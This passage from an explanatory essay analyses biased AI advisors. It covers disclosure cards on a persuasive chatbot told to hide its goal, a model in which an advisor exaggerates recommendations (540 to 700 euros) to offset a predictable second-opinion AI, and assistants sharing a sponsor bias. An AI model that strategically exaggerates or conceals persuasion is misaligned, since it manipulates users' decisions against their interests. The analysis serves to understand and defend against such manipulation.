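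The admission that the chatbot would hide its goal may also have mattered. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. The British chatbot was not necessarily lying, but few real advisors disclose an instruction to conceal what they are doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the stated goal, the method and the concealment together, so their results can't show which of them produced the effect.

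Participants could also rely on their existing opinions about public policy, while many investors probably had no firm view about two fee schedules. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may also be reluctant to report that it did, so their answers could understate how much their views changed.

The chatbot couldn't adapt either, because its server had no data on which card a participant had seen. The advisors in the coin-jar experiments could adapt, and they became more biased. An operator who had to display such a card might switch to arguments that work better on suspicious users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the warning may become less effective as users get used to it, which a single conversation can't show. They also say that operators may misreport their intent unless someone can audit it.

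### An advisor that plans for the second opinion

A second opinion doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but the advisor can still prepare for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models a user who sometimes consults a personal AI whose answer the advisor can predict. The advisor's loss is the squared distance between the user's decision and the advisor's target.

Suppose a user is deciding how much to put into a fund each month and has no prior opinion. The advisor wants the user to invest 500 euros, and the personal AI recommends 300 to everyone who asks. A user who doesn't consult the AI invests what the advisor recommends. A user who consults it trusts both sources equally and invests the average of their recommendations.

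If no one consults the AI, the advisor reaches its target of 500 euros by recommending exactly that amount. If everyone consults it, the advisor reaches the same target by recommending 700, because the average of 700 and 300 is 500.

Now suppose half of users consult the AI, and the advisor doesn't know which half. If it recommends 500, users who consult the AI invest 400, which is 100 less than the advisor wants. If it recommends 700, users who don't consult the AI invest 200 more than it wants. The best compromise is to recommend 540, which leads users who don't consult the AI to invest 540 and those who do to invest 420. The advisor misses its target with both groups because it has to give them the same recommendation.

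| Users who consult the AI | Advisor recommends | Investment without the AI | Investment with the AI | Advisor's typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | – | 0 |
| 25% | 515 | 515 | 408 | 48 |
| 50% | 540 | 540 | 420 | 63 |
| 67% | 567 | 567 | 433 | 67 |
| 90% | 638 | 638 | 469 | 53 |
| 100% | 700 | – | 500 | 0 |

The typical miss, which is the square root of the average loss, peaks when the share of users who consult the AI is 1 − 1/(t + 2), where t is the weight users give the AI divided by the combined weight they give the advisor and their own prior opinion. Here t is 1, so the peak is at two-thirds. If users gave the AI three times that combined weight, the peak would be at 80 percent.

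Hurting the advisor doesn't necessarily help users much. If the best amount for users is 300 euros, their average investment falls only from 500 to 478 euros when two-thirds of them consult the AI, and it is back at 500 when everyone does. Users who skip the second opinion while most others get one are worse off than if the AI didn't exist, because they receive advice exaggerated for users who do get one.

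The model favors the advisor by assuming that it can exaggerate without limit and that users take every recommendation as an honest estimate, however extreme. Over repeated decisions, a user could notice that the gap between the two sources has grown from 200 to 400 euros and start to trust the advisor less. The advisor also needs to know what the AI will say in order to counteract it, so a user gains more from a source that the advisor can't predict. Giving the AI nearly all the weight also helps the user, because it leaves the advisor with little influence. An advisor that can only recommend one of two brands can't exaggerate to offset the AI's advice.

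### Two sources with the same bias

All of this assumes that the second source doesn't share the advisor's bias. Two shopping assistants might run on the same language model or carry ads from the same sponsor. Even assistants from unrelated companies could have the same bias, since most of the models Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsored flights.

Suppose both shopping assistants have the bias described earlier and always make the same mistakes. They never disagree, so the disagreement test never detects the bias. Worse, the user takes their agreement as confirmation. If two independent assistants that are each right 90 percent of the time both name the sponsor's brand, the probability that it is the better buy is almost 99 percent. If two assistants with the same bias both name it, the probability is 56 percent, the same as with one of them. The user in the personal-AI model mistakes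 agreement for confirmation because the model assumes they treat the two sources' errors as unrelated.

The safest second opinion comes from a source the sponsor can't influence, such as a price list or the user's own measurements. This is why guessers who drew their own balls in the advisor-guesser game followed fewer wrong hints.

### Warnings against good advice

A warning can also make users reject advice that would have helped them. The researchers estimated that the intent card reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, which included left-wing and right-wing positions. Anyone who favors some of those policies would have to consider part of that reduction harmful. The experiment can't show how large that part is, because there is no correct level of support for a policy to compare the results with.

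Chung and Harbaugh's game has right answers, and moderate suspicion cost users little in it. If users accepted recommendations of A only when the alternative was worth less than $4.50, they would accept 45 percent of them, which matches the observed rate. They would lose about 26 cents per recommendation compared with using the best cut-off of $6.80, because the advice they wrongly rejected would be only slightly better on average than the alternative they took. Rejecting every recommendation of A would cost about $2.31, nearly nine times as much.

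Over many rounds, a mistaken warning does more harm if the user can't find out that it was wrong. A user who stops following a good advisor can stay suspicious because they no longer see how its advice turns out, which is known as the hot stove effect. A user with an independent second source can keep comparing the two without following either, and would notice that their disagreements favour no one in particular.
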